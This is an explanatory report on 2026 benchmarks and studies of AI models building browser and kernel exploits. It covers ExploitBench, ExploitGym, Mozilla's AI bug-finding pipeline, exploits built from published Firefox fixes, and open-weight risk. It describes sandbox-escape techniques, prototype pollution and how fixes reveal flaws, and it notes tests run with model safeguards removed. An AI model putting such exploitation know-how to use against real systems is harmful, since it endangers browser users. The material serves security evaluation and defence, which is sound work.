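Mythos Preview's successful escapes from the V8 sandbox took a little over two hours on average. Bugcrowd compares the model to a well-trained exploitation specialist, though not to the very best. The comparison is an expert's judgement, since no people attempted the benchmark under the same conditions.

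### ExploitGym: the same attacks with protections off and on

Wang and colleagues collected 520 flaws from 161 open-source projects, such as the video software FFmpeg, plus 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel. A model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The model then has two hours to gain code execution and prove it by retrieving a secret it has no legitimate way to read. Another model checks whether the exploit used the supplied flaw.

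In the main setting, with protections off, Mythos Preview solved 157 of the 898 tasks and Opus 4.6 solved 15. Wang and colleagues then reran each model's successes with the protections on. They used address randomisation for all three types of target. For V8, they also turned on the V8 sandbox. For ordinary programs, they added stack canaries, which are secret values that reveal when an attacker has overwritten part of a program's memory. For the kernel, they added a restriction that keeps ordinary users away from some of its code.

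The table shows the number of tasks each model solved with protections off, then on.

| Model | Open-source programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 | 6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 12 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 15 → 0 | 0% |
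| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 12 → 0 | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 0 | 0% |

This is the most direct published measurement of how much a test with fewer protections overstates what a model can do. Across all targets, Mythos Preview solved 3.5 times as many tasks with protections off as with them on. The ratio was nearly 6 for GPT-5.5 and 18 for GPT-5.4. On V8 alone, it was 2.2 for Mythos Preview and 9 for GPT-5.5. Because the ratio varies by model and target, dividing the result of a reduced test by a standard number can't show what would happen with the protections on.

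Opus 4.6, which had produced the March Firefox exploits, could not repeat any of its successes with protections on. GPT-5.5 solved 27 V8 tasks with protections off and three with them on, while GPT-5.4 solved 15 and none. The protections had the least effect on the strongest model, Mythos Preview, except in the kernel tasks. There, Mythos Preview repeated only three of its 12 successes with protections on, while GPT-5.5 repeated eight of 22.

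These figures don't completely isolate the effect of the protections. Each result comes from a single attempt, and a model that succeeds once may fail the next time under the same conditions. In ExploitBench, Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two of three runs on the flaws it could exploit. At that rate, it would have repeated only about 25 of its 38 V8 successes in a second run with the protections still off. Wang and colleagues don't report a second run, so part of the fall to 17 may be chance.

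They also reran only the tasks a model had already solved, which leaves out any it might have solved for the first time with the protections on. The results combine all the protections for each target, so they don't separate the effect of the V8 sandbox from that of address randomisation.

The exploits that still worked with protections on often relied on published techniques. Some escaped the V8 sandbox using methods researchers had described in 2024, and some got past address randomisation by changing only part of an address and guessing the rest. These methods may stop working when developers fix the underlying weaknesses, so an exploit that works against an old version with its protections on may not work against the current one.

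The choice of flaws also affects the results. Many of ExploitGym's V8 flaws came from Google's automatic bug-finding system, and models exploited these less often than flaws reported by people. With the V8 sandbox on, Mythos Preview exploited 9 per cent of the V8 flaws in ExploitGym, compared with 44 per cent in ExploitBench without reminders, but ExploitBench also gave it three runs instead of one and supplied the fix.

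One of those automatically found flaws shows why a crash is a poor guide to danger. The input that triggered it crashed only a debugging version of V8, and produced a harmless error message in the normal version. GPT-5.4 identified the cause of the error, found another way to reach the flaw, and exploited it to execute code, but could not do so with the protections on.

### Help, memory and the companies' role

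Both benchmarks begin after somebody has found the flaw. ExploitBench supplies the fix, and many fixes come with a test that triggers the flaw. ExploitGym supplies a triggering input but normally withholds the fix. ExploitBench's starting point is realistic for attacks on N-days in open-source software, because the attacker can usually read the fix too. Someone looking for a zero-day has neither a fix nor a triggering input to start from.

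The models may also have learned about some of these flaws in training. Lee and Brumley found that models recalled general techniques, much as a human researcher would, but do not claim to have ruled out memorised solutions. Their checker rejects exploits with copied memory addresses, which blocks only the simplest kind of copying.

Two of Mythos Preview's exploits are better evidence that it did more than reproduce memorized exploits. According to Bugcrowd, no public exploit existed for CVE-2024-0519. For CVE-2023-6702, the public exploits worked only some of the time, while the model built one that worked almost every time. Lee and the person who wrote an earlier exploit had privately discussed the plan the model used, but dismissed it as too complex.

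Memorisation matters less for N-days than for zero-days. An attacker can use a public exploit that a model has memorised against anyone who hasn't updated, but the model's recall of that exploit is little evidence of how it would handle a flaw nobody has written about.

The ExploitGym scores also come from models running without their usual safeguards. When Wang and colleagues restored OpenAI's standard filters, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards any exploit, and the filters stopped 88 per cent of attempts before the model took its first action. The test used ordinary prompts, so it doesn't show how well the filters would work against an attacker who disguised the requests.

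Some low scores have little to do with skill. Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than the older Opus 4.6, partly because it often decided early that a flaw was impossible to exploit. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds.

University researchers designed ExploitGym, but its authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose models it tested. Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions, whereas Cheng and colleagues say that all models had identical prompts.

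In Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, Claude alone judged whether an exploit had used the supplied flaw. In a check against human experts, Claude got 56 of 58 cases right, and in the other two it credited exploits that had used a different flaw. Such errors could have raised Anthropic's scores slightly, but not by enough to explain the difference between 157 and 15.

Accounts of ExploitBench also disagree about Anthropic's role. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic provided credits for using its models but had no part in the measurements, while Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic ran all the Claude models itself. In either case, the automatic checker leaves less room for favourable judgements.

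Bugcrowd has a commercial interest too, because it sells AI companies practice tasks that train models in skills such as exploitation. Lee and Brumley designed ExploitBench so that developers could use it for training, and published its code. Later models may therefore score higher partly because they have practised on the same flaws or similar ones.

### Scores since May

By July, a publicly released model had scored nearly as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports 73.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's main model at the time, and 74.2 per cent for Mythos Preview. Seven weeks earlier, Cheng and colleagues had expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available in six to 12 months.

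Epoch AI explains that the benchmark's public score is the average share of the 16 capabilities a model demonstrates, not the share of flaws it fully exploits. A model that completed Tiers 5 to 3 on every flaw would score 56 per cent without ever escaping the V8 sandbox. ExploitGym scores instead give the share of tasks solved.

| Model | ExploitBench, V8 sandbox on | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 47.9% | 13.4%, 15.1% or 25.95%, depending on the report |
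| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.5% | 24.9% in two hours, 33.7% in six |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 74.2% | 17.5% in two hours, protections off |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 78% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Not reported | 39.5% |

GPT-5.5's three reported ExploitGym scores vary widely with the test conditions. It scored lowest in Wang and colleagues' test, where it solved 120 tasks with protections off. OpenAI's July announcement gives 15.1 per cent. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives 25.95 per cent, alongside 39.5 per cent for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version specialised for security work. Neither of the later reports explains the difference or states which protections were on, so scores from different reports are not safe to compare.

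In August, OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber to approved security professionals. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the model beat both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5-Cyber on ExploitGym. On ExploitBench, however, GPT-5.6 Sol did better within the standard 300 turns, though the gap narrowed with 600. OpenAI describes ExploitBench as the harder test because it leaves more protections on, such as the V8 sandbox. This implies that OpenAI ran ExploitGym with at least some of them off, but it used its own version of that benchmark and did not list the settings. Specialised training therefore brought a clear gain only on the test with fewer protections.

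Models that score high on these benchmarks have not always succeeded against well-defended systems. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol could find vulnerabilities and build parts of exploits, but could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, an outside assessment, also found that the model had clear limitations against such targets.

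OpenAI has since used GPT-5.6-Cyber to study V8. The model found two previously unknown vulnerabilities that together made it possible to corrupt memory and escape the V8 sandbox, so it was not limited to old flaws with published fixes. An attacker using them in Chrome would still have had to escape the process sandbox. OpenAI's researchers confirmed the findings and reported them to Google, which issued a fix.

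## Spring and summer 2026: browser makers use the same models to fix bugs

In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox, more than in all of 2025, and language models had found most of them. Some of the bugs might have let an attacker escape the process sandbox, a barrier that was missing from the March experiment. Firefox's chief technology officer concluded that defenders could now win for good, but later bug counts do not yet show that flaws in Firefox or Chrome are running out.

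### From a source file to a fix

Mozilla had earlier used GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to read risky code and report apparent flaws, but too many of the reports were wrong for the method to be useful on a large scale. In early 2026 Mozilla built a new system on top of its fuzzing tools. The new system requires the model to back up each claim with a test that anyone can rerun.

Mozilla first chooses a file or function to search, using both human judgement and automated signals. Anthropic leaves more of this choice to the model. Carlini and colleagues had it score each file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, then searched the highest-scoring files first.

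Mozilla then gives the model a temporary virtual machine and tells it to look for a flaw in that file. The model reads the code, works out what might go wrong and writes a test case to trigger the error. It runs the test in a Firefox build with a sanitizer. If the sanitizer reports nothing, the system has the model try again. A second model reviews the results before any engineer sees them, according to *Mozilla*, a Techzine news report on the system.

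This removes nearly all false alarms. In Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026), Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead put the total at fewer than 15. Most came from tests that had first changed some condition, for example by switching on a setting meant only for testing. Grinstead said the method is reliable as long as success is clearly defined, as it is for memory errors.

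The system saves the findings and destroys the virtual machine. Mozilla then removes duplicates of bugs it already knows about, rates the severity of the rest, and has engineers write, review and test the fixes before releasing them. More than 100 people contributed code. An attacker can skip most of these later steps, because they need only one usable flaw and don't have to fix it.

### The 423 fixes of April

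Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 bugs that Claude Mythos Preview found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. The table shows fixes from all sources. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, took the figures from Mozilla's chart.

| Period | Security bugs fixed in Firefox |
|---|---|
| 2025, monthly average | 21.5 |
| January 2026 | 25 |
| February 2026 | 61 |
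| March 2026 | 76 |
| April 2026 | 423 |

Outsiders reported 41 of the April bugs. Mozilla found another 111 itself, in three roughly equal groups: bugs that Mythos Preview found but Mozilla fixed in other releases, bugs that other models found, and bugs from older methods such as fuzzing. Mozilla's system therefore found about 345 of the 423.

The other 78 or so alone were more than three times the monthly average for 2025. Mozilla noticed a significant rise in reports from outside researchers in early 2026, and some of those researchers were probably using models too.

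Mozilla was clearing a backlog of old bugs in April, so the jump that month does not mean that Firefox had become less safe. Fuzzers had for years missed one of these bugs, in the code that lays out tables, where an enormous number of rows could overflow a counter.

### Severity ratings and practical exploits

Mozilla rates a flaw as high severity if normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger it. A flaw is moderate if it would otherwise be rated high but needs the victim to do something unusual and complicated. Low-severity flaws are mostly annoyances, such as harmless crashes.

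Mozilla reserves its "critical" rating for flaws that are already public or that attackers are known to be using. These flaws are technically no worse than those it rates high-severity. In July, for instance, Mozilla (2026) gave the critical rating to two flaws fixed in Firefox 152.0.6. Exploit code for both was public, but Mozilla knew of no attacks. Chrome's "critical" rating describes the damage an attack could do, so the two browsers' ratings are not comparable.

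Mozilla says a high-severity bug is usually only one part of an exploit chain. For example, a flaw in the JIT compiler lets an attacker run code only in a sandboxed process that handles a single site.

The rating is also based on crash symptoms rather than a working exploit. In its advisory for Firefox 152.0.4, Mozilla (2026) presumes that attackers could have used some of the memory bugs to run code "with enough effort". If engineers tried to exploit every bug, they would sometimes dismiss a dangerous one by mistake and have less time to find and fix others.

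An attacker may have been able to exploit only a small share of the 180 high-severity bugs, though the actual share is unknown. In Anthropic's April test, Mythos Preview exploited only four distinct flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, even without the process sandbox. But even a small share could be dangerous, because if one in 20 were exploitable, an attacker would have had nine bugs to choose from.

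### Searching for sandbox escapes

Mozilla's first experiments with the system used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for sandbox escapes. Mozilla assumes that an attacker has already taken over the sandboxed content process, so the model doesn't have to break into it first. The model may change Firefox's source code to imitate the attacker, as long as the changed code runs only inside that process. The model then tries to make the privileged parent process do something unsafe.

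This makes the search much cheaper, just as testing each stage of a chain separately saves an attacker money. Attackers can use this method too, since Firefox's source code is public.

Several of the bugs Mozilla has published are potential sandbox escapes. In one, a compromised content process could send the parent process any image as browser wallpaper. The parent process would decode the image, so an attacker who also knew of a flaw in the image decoder might have been able to take over the parent. Fuzzing is poorly suited to finding this kind of bug, because nothing crashes unless the image also triggers a flaw in the decoder. To find it, the model had to recognise that the parent process was trusting data from an untrusted source.

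Mozilla labeled none of the 22 vulnerabilities from the January search as sandbox escapes. But when Mozilla used the same model to look for escapes, it found many previously unknown flaws in the code that Firefox's processes use to work together. The lack of escapes in January may therefore have been due as much to where Anthropic searched as to what Opus 4.6 could do.

These reports make it more plausible that models could produce the second half of a full exploit chain. None of them describes a full chain, though, because the model started with control of the content process and only had to demonstrate a flaw.

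### Frozen prototypes

The models repeatedly failed to escape using prototype pollution, a method that had worked for outside researchers in earlier years. Objects in JavaScript inherit properties from a shared object called a prototype. Firefox runs some of its own JavaScript in the parent process. If an attacker can change a prototype there, every object that inherits from it may change too, and trusted code can then do what the attacker wants.

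After receiving several reports of such escapes, Mozilla froze the prototypes by default, so that nothing can alter them, rather than fixing each one separately. When its engineers later read the logs of the model's work, they saw many attempts at prototype pollution, which the freeze had blocked.

The models had the source code and could try as often as their budget allowed, so this is good evidence that the defence is what Carlini and colleagues call a hard barrier, rather than an inconvenience. An attacker who finds another place where the parent process mishandles a property still can't get past it. Mozilla hasn't said how many attempts the models made.

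The same system found other ways out of the sandbox, so the result does not vindicate layered defences in general, although Brian Honan, a security consultant quoted by Help Net Security, thought it did. The system also found a gap in RLBox, a structural defence that confines third-party libraries inside a Firefox process. RLBox must check each value that passes from the library to the rest of the browser, and one of those checks was incomplete. A defence that depends on many correct checks gives a model more places to look for a mistake than one that simply forbids a change.

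### Chrome's fixes

Google's fixes also increased, reaching a record 429 Chrome vulnerabilities in June, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026). Chrome 158, released on 17 November, fixed 204 security issues, six of them critical. Claude helped find several of the 204, according to *What Is AI-Assisted Vulnerability Research?* (Dixon, 2026), so Google benefits from a competitor's model as well as its own Big Sleep agent.

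OpenAI explains that the first of the two V8 flaws GPT-5.6-Cyber found over the summer was in the compiler, which wrongly skipped a check when converting values to whole numbers. A script could not escape Chrome's V8 sandbox with that flaw alone, so the model needed the second. The sandbox thus doubled the number of flaws an attacker needed, whereas freezing the prototypes in Firefox blocked the attack route altogether.

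### The case that defenders will win

Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, makes the case for defenders in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026). He concedes that attackers have had the advantage until now, because a browser is too large to check completely and an attacker needs only one weak point. Browser makers therefore never expected to eliminate exploits. They tried to make exploits so expensive that few people could afford them, and so valuable that those few would hesitate to use them.

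According to Holley, attackers benefited from the gap between the bugs machines could find and the bugs people could find. Fuzzing let both sides find the easy bugs, but only scarce experts could find the rest. An attacker could have an expert spend months looking for a single bug, while the defender had to find them all. If models can find every bug an expert can, finding bugs becomes easy for both sides. The defender gains more, because each fix takes the bug away from every attacker who might have found it.

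Mozilla has found no kind of bug that people can find and Mythos Preview cannot. It also hasn't seen the model find a bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. Holley infers from this that the bugs in Firefox are finite and can be found, and doubts that future models will discover entirely new kinds. The first observation is hard to verify, because comparing people with models leaves out any bug that neither has found.

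Carlini and colleagues also expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, and they compare models to fuzzers. Fuzzers helped attackers find flaws faster, as people had feared, but fuzzing is now a routine part of defending software. But they say attackers could gain more in the short term if AI companies release models carelessly.

Early access is meant to prevent this. Anthropic gave Mozilla access to Mythos Preview months before comparable models were widely available, and OpenAI offers its specialised security models only to approved users. Such a lead is temporary. By July, a publicly released model had almost matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, although that model's safeguards block many requests for exploits.

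Access to source code gives defenders less of an advantage with browsers, because attackers can read most of the code too. But browser makers have private bug reports, special test builds and engineers who know the code, and they can check a change before it reaches users.

### The case for attackers

Attackers still need only one weak point in each layer, so fixing 95 per cent of a browser's bugs doesn't make it 95 per cent safer. Fixes help most when they remove the bugs attackers would have found. If attackers look in different places or use better models than browser makers do, they may find one that remains.

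Developers also keep adding code, which brings new flaws. In a hypothetical example, a browser has 1,000 unknown flaws. Its makers remove half of the remaining flaws each year, while new code adds 100. After four years 250 are left, and the number never falls below 200, because at that level the makers add flaws as fast as they remove them. If checking new code before release cuts the new flaws to ten a year, the number falls towards 20. Mozilla's plan to have models scan every code change could therefore matter more in the long run than the 423 fixes in April.

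Holley acknowledges in a footnote that as AI writes more code, programs may become too complex for people to understand, and the difficulty of finding bugs could grow as fast as models' ability to find them.

何 reports that security fixes now take up 27 per cent of the Firefox team's engineering effort, up from about 10 per cent a year earlier. Ajit Varma, the head of Firefox, is fairly optimistic that his engineers can fix flaws before attackers use them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned that the large number of flaws could lead to more outages if companies handle them badly.

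Flaws in other software can also put browser users at risk, because an attacker can use one in the operating system to escape the process sandbox. By April, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1 per cent of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found across all the software Anthropic had tested.

Attackers can also learn from each fix where the flaw was. *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Mozilla has seen signs that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, can use Firefox's fixes to attack older versions.

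*Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*, a November editorial in the Times Leader newspaper, argues that defenders are ahead for now. It cites a Google report that attackers had exploited only about 0.2 per cent of the flaws found, while monthly disclosures roughly doubled in the first half of 2026. The low percentage is less reassuring than it looks, because doubling the number of disclosed flaws halves the share exploited even if attackers exploit just as many as before.

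### Whether the supply of bugs is shrinking

If Holley is right, the number of new bugs should eventually fall. Firefox 159, released in late October, fixed 167 security bugs, dozens of them found with OpenAI's tools, according to TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026). That figure is for a single release, while the April figure of 423 covers a whole month. Mozilla released a new version about every two weeks between Firefox 155, on 1 September, and Firefox 159, so at 167 bugs per release it would have been fixing more than 300 a month. The usual pace was probably slower, since TecStudio calls the Firefox 159 batch one of the largest in recent months.

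Chrome's figures show no clear decline. Chrome now has a major release every two weeks, so the 204 fixes in Chrome 158 imply a monthly pace close to June's record.

Changes in record-keeping can distort these comparisons. For Firefox 150, Mozilla grouped 316 bugs it had found itself under three CVE numbers, the public identifiers for vulnerabilities. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each such bug. The same 316 bugs would produce 316 entries today. Braun and Kerschbaumer warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, partly because software makers don't have to assign numbers to bugs they discover themselves.

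Even a perfect count of the bugs found would depend on how hard people were looking. Models improved between April and November, and Mozilla had its engineers spend more of their time on security. A steady count could therefore mean that bugs were getting harder to find.

The overlap between independent searches would be more informative. Suppose one team finds 200 flaws and another finds 100, including 50 that the first team also found. The first team has found half of the second team's flaws, so it may have found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 400. If the overlap were only five, the estimate would be 4,000. Similar models tend to find similar flaws, so this method would probably underestimate the total.

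The published accounts don't say how many of the same Firefox bugs different models found, but some evidence suggests that a later model can find many bugs that an earlier one missed. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously undisclosed vulnerabilities in Firefox (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). Some of the 81 may have been in code added after Mozilla's first searches, and OpenAI's figure doesn't show how many known bugs the model also found.

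Researchers also kept finding flaws in parts of Firefox that models had already searched. In August, Mozilla (2026) credited an OpenAI researcher with finding at least two high-severity flaws in the JavaScript engine, where Anthropic had begun its search in January.

Mozilla had been using models to look for sandbox escapes since the spring, but outside researchers kept reporting them too. Yaqoub Aldurayhim reported at least one that Mozilla fixed in July (Mozilla, 2026) and two more that it fixed in September (Mozilla, 2026).

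## June to November 2026: exploits built from published fixes

Mozilla and Google published hundreds of fixes in 2026. Attackers could learn from each fix where the flaw had been, and computers that had not yet been updated still had it. Experts used to need weeks to turn a fix into an exploit. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview could do it in hours, though only in a JavaScript shell. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, had built attacks on the full Firefox browser with the process sandbox on.

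### How a fix points to a flaw

Mozilla and Google develop most of their browser code in public, so anyone can compare a file before and after a change. If a change adds a line that checks whether a list has become shorter, an attacker can learn which function had the bug, what it failed to check, and roughly what a script has to do to trigger it. This saves them from searching thousands of files that may contain nothing useful. They still have to find a way for a web page to reach that function under the right conditions, and then build exploit primitives from the error.

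Browser makers can hide some of the clues to a vulnerability. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after releasing a fix. It also describes security fixes in the public code as ordinary improvements, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*. Attackers can still see the code change itself.

An attacker who builds the exploit before the browser's maker releases the fix can use it against everybody, including people who install every update on the day it appears. Once the fix is released, the exploit works only against people who haven't yet updated.

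Defenders often used to have weeks to install a fix before attackers exploited the flaw. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that the WannaCry worm struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw it used. They also cite a 2020 Mandiant analysis of 25 N-days, which found that attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of them.

### Anthropic's test of 18 Firefox fixes

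Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, chose 18 security fixes for SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine, 15 from Firefox 148 and 3 from Firefox 149. For each fix, they gave six Claude models the public code change, the component's name, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. They removed the regression test, a script that developers add to make sure a bug doesn't return. The models had no internet access and could not see Mozilla's advisory or its private bug report.

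As in March, the engine ran as a JavaScript shell, without the process sandbox or the rest of Firefox. A model first had to write a script that crashed the old version but not the fixed one. It then had to turn the crash into an exploit that read a random secret from a file scripts cannot normally reach, again only on the old version.

With three trials per flaw, Claude Opus 4.5 crashed the engine using two of the 18 flaws, the newer Opus 4.8 using 11, and Mythos Preview using 14. Mythos Preview produced its first crash in about 12 minutes and 13 of the 14 within 40 minutes. When Xiao and colleagues gave the three best models 50 trials per flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded in all 50 with seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so with one.

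The models differed more at the next stage. Mythos Preview exploited eight of the 18 flaws, Opus 4.8 two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 one each. The other two models exploited none. Mythos Preview built its first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. These times combine the fastest of three trials at each stage, so an attacker who ran a single trial would usually wait longer.

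In April, almost all of Mythos Preview's successes in the Firefox shell used the same two flaws. Here it exploited eight different flaws, so flaws it can exploit do not seem rare among those Mozilla fixes in the engine.

The median gap between publishing a fix and releasing it was 19 days. If Mythos Preview had started when Mozilla published the fix that the model exploited fastest, it would have had the exploit about 18 days before Firefox 148 came out. Mozilla had recently begun releasing minor updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. Braun and Kerschbaumer report that it also moved to a faster overall release cycle in September.

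Xiao and colleagues conclude that a lone operator with no specialised expertise can now turn a month's fixes into working exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars. The Firefox test doesn't fully support this conclusion. No such operator took part, and Anthropic's specialists built the test setup. The exploits would still have to get past the process sandbox. The public models also ran with their safeguards off. The researchers told the models which changes were security fixes, but a real attacker would have to pick these out from all the other changes to Firefox.

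The same researchers repeated the test on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel. Because its source code is secret, the models had to compare compiled programs. Mythos Preview built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at about $2,000 each. Such exploits could also be used to escape a browser's process sandbox. But the test started from an ordinary user account, which has more rights than a Chrome renderer, so some of the eight might not have worked from inside a browser.

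### Outdated browsers inside other programs

Many desktop programs contain a browser that their users cannot update themselves. Electron, a widely used framework, lets developers build a desktop program out of web pages and ship it with its own copy of the Chromium browser. The security company Hacktron's *i let claude opus to write me a chrome exploit*, an account of a trial in April, lists the copies of Chromium on its author's machine.

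| Program | Chromium version | Process sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | 146 | On |
| Notion | 144 | On |
| Cursor | 142 | On |
| Discord | 138 | Off in the main window |
| Slack | 132 | On |

Chrome had a major release every four weeks at the time, so Discord's copy, which was eight versions behind Claude Desktop's, was about seven months behind. Slack's was more than a year behind. Every flaw that Google had fixed and published in the meantime was potentially useful against these programs.

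Hacktron had Claude Opus 4.6 build an exploit for the Chromium in Discord. The model cost $2,283 to run and needed about 20 hours of guidance from a person. At an assumed $100 an hour, that labour would nearly double the cost. Hacktron had written exploits for Electron programs itself, so the trial is not evidence that a beginner could do the same with the model.

Hacktron attacked Discord's main window, which ran without the process sandbox. According to Hacktron, an attack on a program with the sandbox on takes three bugs, the last of which is a sandbox escape. An attacker didn't need that third bug in Discord's main window, but would still have needed a way to run their own script there.

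In July, Hacktron reported that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had used published fixes to build a renderer exploit for a recent version of Chrome. That version was a harder target than Discord's old Chromium, but the exploit did not include an escape from the process sandbox. Both results come from the company's own account.

### GLM 5.3 against six Firefox releases

Epoch AI's study removed several of the simplifications in these tests. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM 5.3 attacked complete copies of Firefox with the browser's protections on. The Chinese company Z.ai had released the model in August.

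The researchers wanted to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. For each Firefox version, they gave the model the browser, a few simple tools, and only the information that was public on the day of release. They told it to look for fixes that were not yet in the released version. According to Cornelißen, the model then worked alone and decided which changes were security fixes and which flaws to combine. The models in Anthropic's test did not have to make these choices.

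The goal was a web page that would read a file from the visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. The model succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, from 156.0 to 158.0.1. It had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest success took 12 hours. With the same access, an attacker could steal saved passwords or the login cookies that keep a browser signed in to websites.

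Ament and colleagues report that in one attempt, GLM 5.3 found an upcoming fix for a memory bug and used it to read and change memory inside the browser. Firefox's protections still kept it from the file. The model then did work that CyberGym had hardly tested, going through several more stages, diagnosing crashes and dropping approaches that failed, until a visit to the page was enough to give it access to the file.

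Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole Firefox project, including preliminary tests and an offline environment that simulated the outside world, cost more than $100,000, or about $17,000 for each of the six exploits. Some of that money went to keeping later information from the model, which an attacker targeting the current version would not need to do. But an attacker would still have to learn which tools and instructions work, so $1,000 is closer to the cost of an additional exploit than of the first.

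Six releases in 40 days is about one a week. An attacker who started on release day and took two days to build an exploit would therefore have had about five days to use it before the next release, or longer if Mozilla was saving the fix for a later version.

### The escape flaw fixed in Firefox 159

All of GLM 5.3's attacks on the most recent Firefox versions relied on both a flaw from a published fix and a separate, unpublished flaw that let the model bypass Firefox's normal protections. So the attacks were part N-day and part zero-day. Epoch AI reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October.

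GLM 5.3 apparently found this flaw without being told about it by the researchers. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox*, a Russian news report, says the model rediscovered it in every case. If so, the flaw was easy enough for a freely available model to find repeatedly, and other people could have found it the same way. Mozilla had been using models to look for sandbox escapes since the spring but had still not fixed this one.

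All six successes used the same flaw in the second layer, so they are not six separate measurements of how well Firefox resists attack. If Mozilla had fixed the flaw in August, the model would have had to find another escape for each version or fail. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make such attacks harder, but their results can't show how much harder because they come from versions that still had the flaw.

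There were other sandbox escapes, however. Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* counts 13 flaws in Mozilla's advisory for Firefox 159 that allowed one. Mozilla's staff reported 12 of them, and an independent researcher reported the other. None is credited to Epoch AI, so Mozilla may have classified Epoch's flaw differently.

Epoch AI showed only that its attack could read files, which does not prove a full chain. An attacker might do this by getting the trusted parent process to send a file's contents, without running any code in that process. The attacker could then steal passwords but not necessarily install a program. The theft would still be serious for most victims, and it goes well beyond what the March exploits could have done in a real browser.

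### Why Chrome held out

Ament and colleagues spent around $100,000 trying similar attacks on Chrome, and none succeeded. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might have changed the result.

In tests by Anthropic, GLM 5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts at the ExploitBench flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). ExploitBench uses old versions of V8 and leaves out the process sandbox, so either of current Chrome's two sandboxes could have stopped the model.

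The difference between the browsers might also be due to a single flaw. GLM 5.3 found one usable escape in Firefox and none in Chrome. Without that flaw, the model might have failed against Firefox too, and a similar flaw in Chrome might have allowed it to succeed there. This one comparison cannot show whether Chrome's design is better or Google was luckier that autumn.

The failures prove little, as a rough calculation shows. If the whole $100,000 had gone on 100 attempts at $1,000 each, a model with a 3 per cent chance of success per attempt would still have had about a one in 20 chance of failing every time. At that success rate, an exploit would cost about $33,000 on average, less than 2 per cent of Crowdfense's minimum offer of $2 million for a Chrome chain. The real chance could also be zero, if the model could not find any usable escape, and then a larger budget would not help.

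### Why open weights matter

GLM 5.3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that an open release permanently gives up these options, because people can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them. AISI considers the time open models take to catch up with closed ones important because defenders can use it to prepare.

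The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM 5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, and found its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier, in February.

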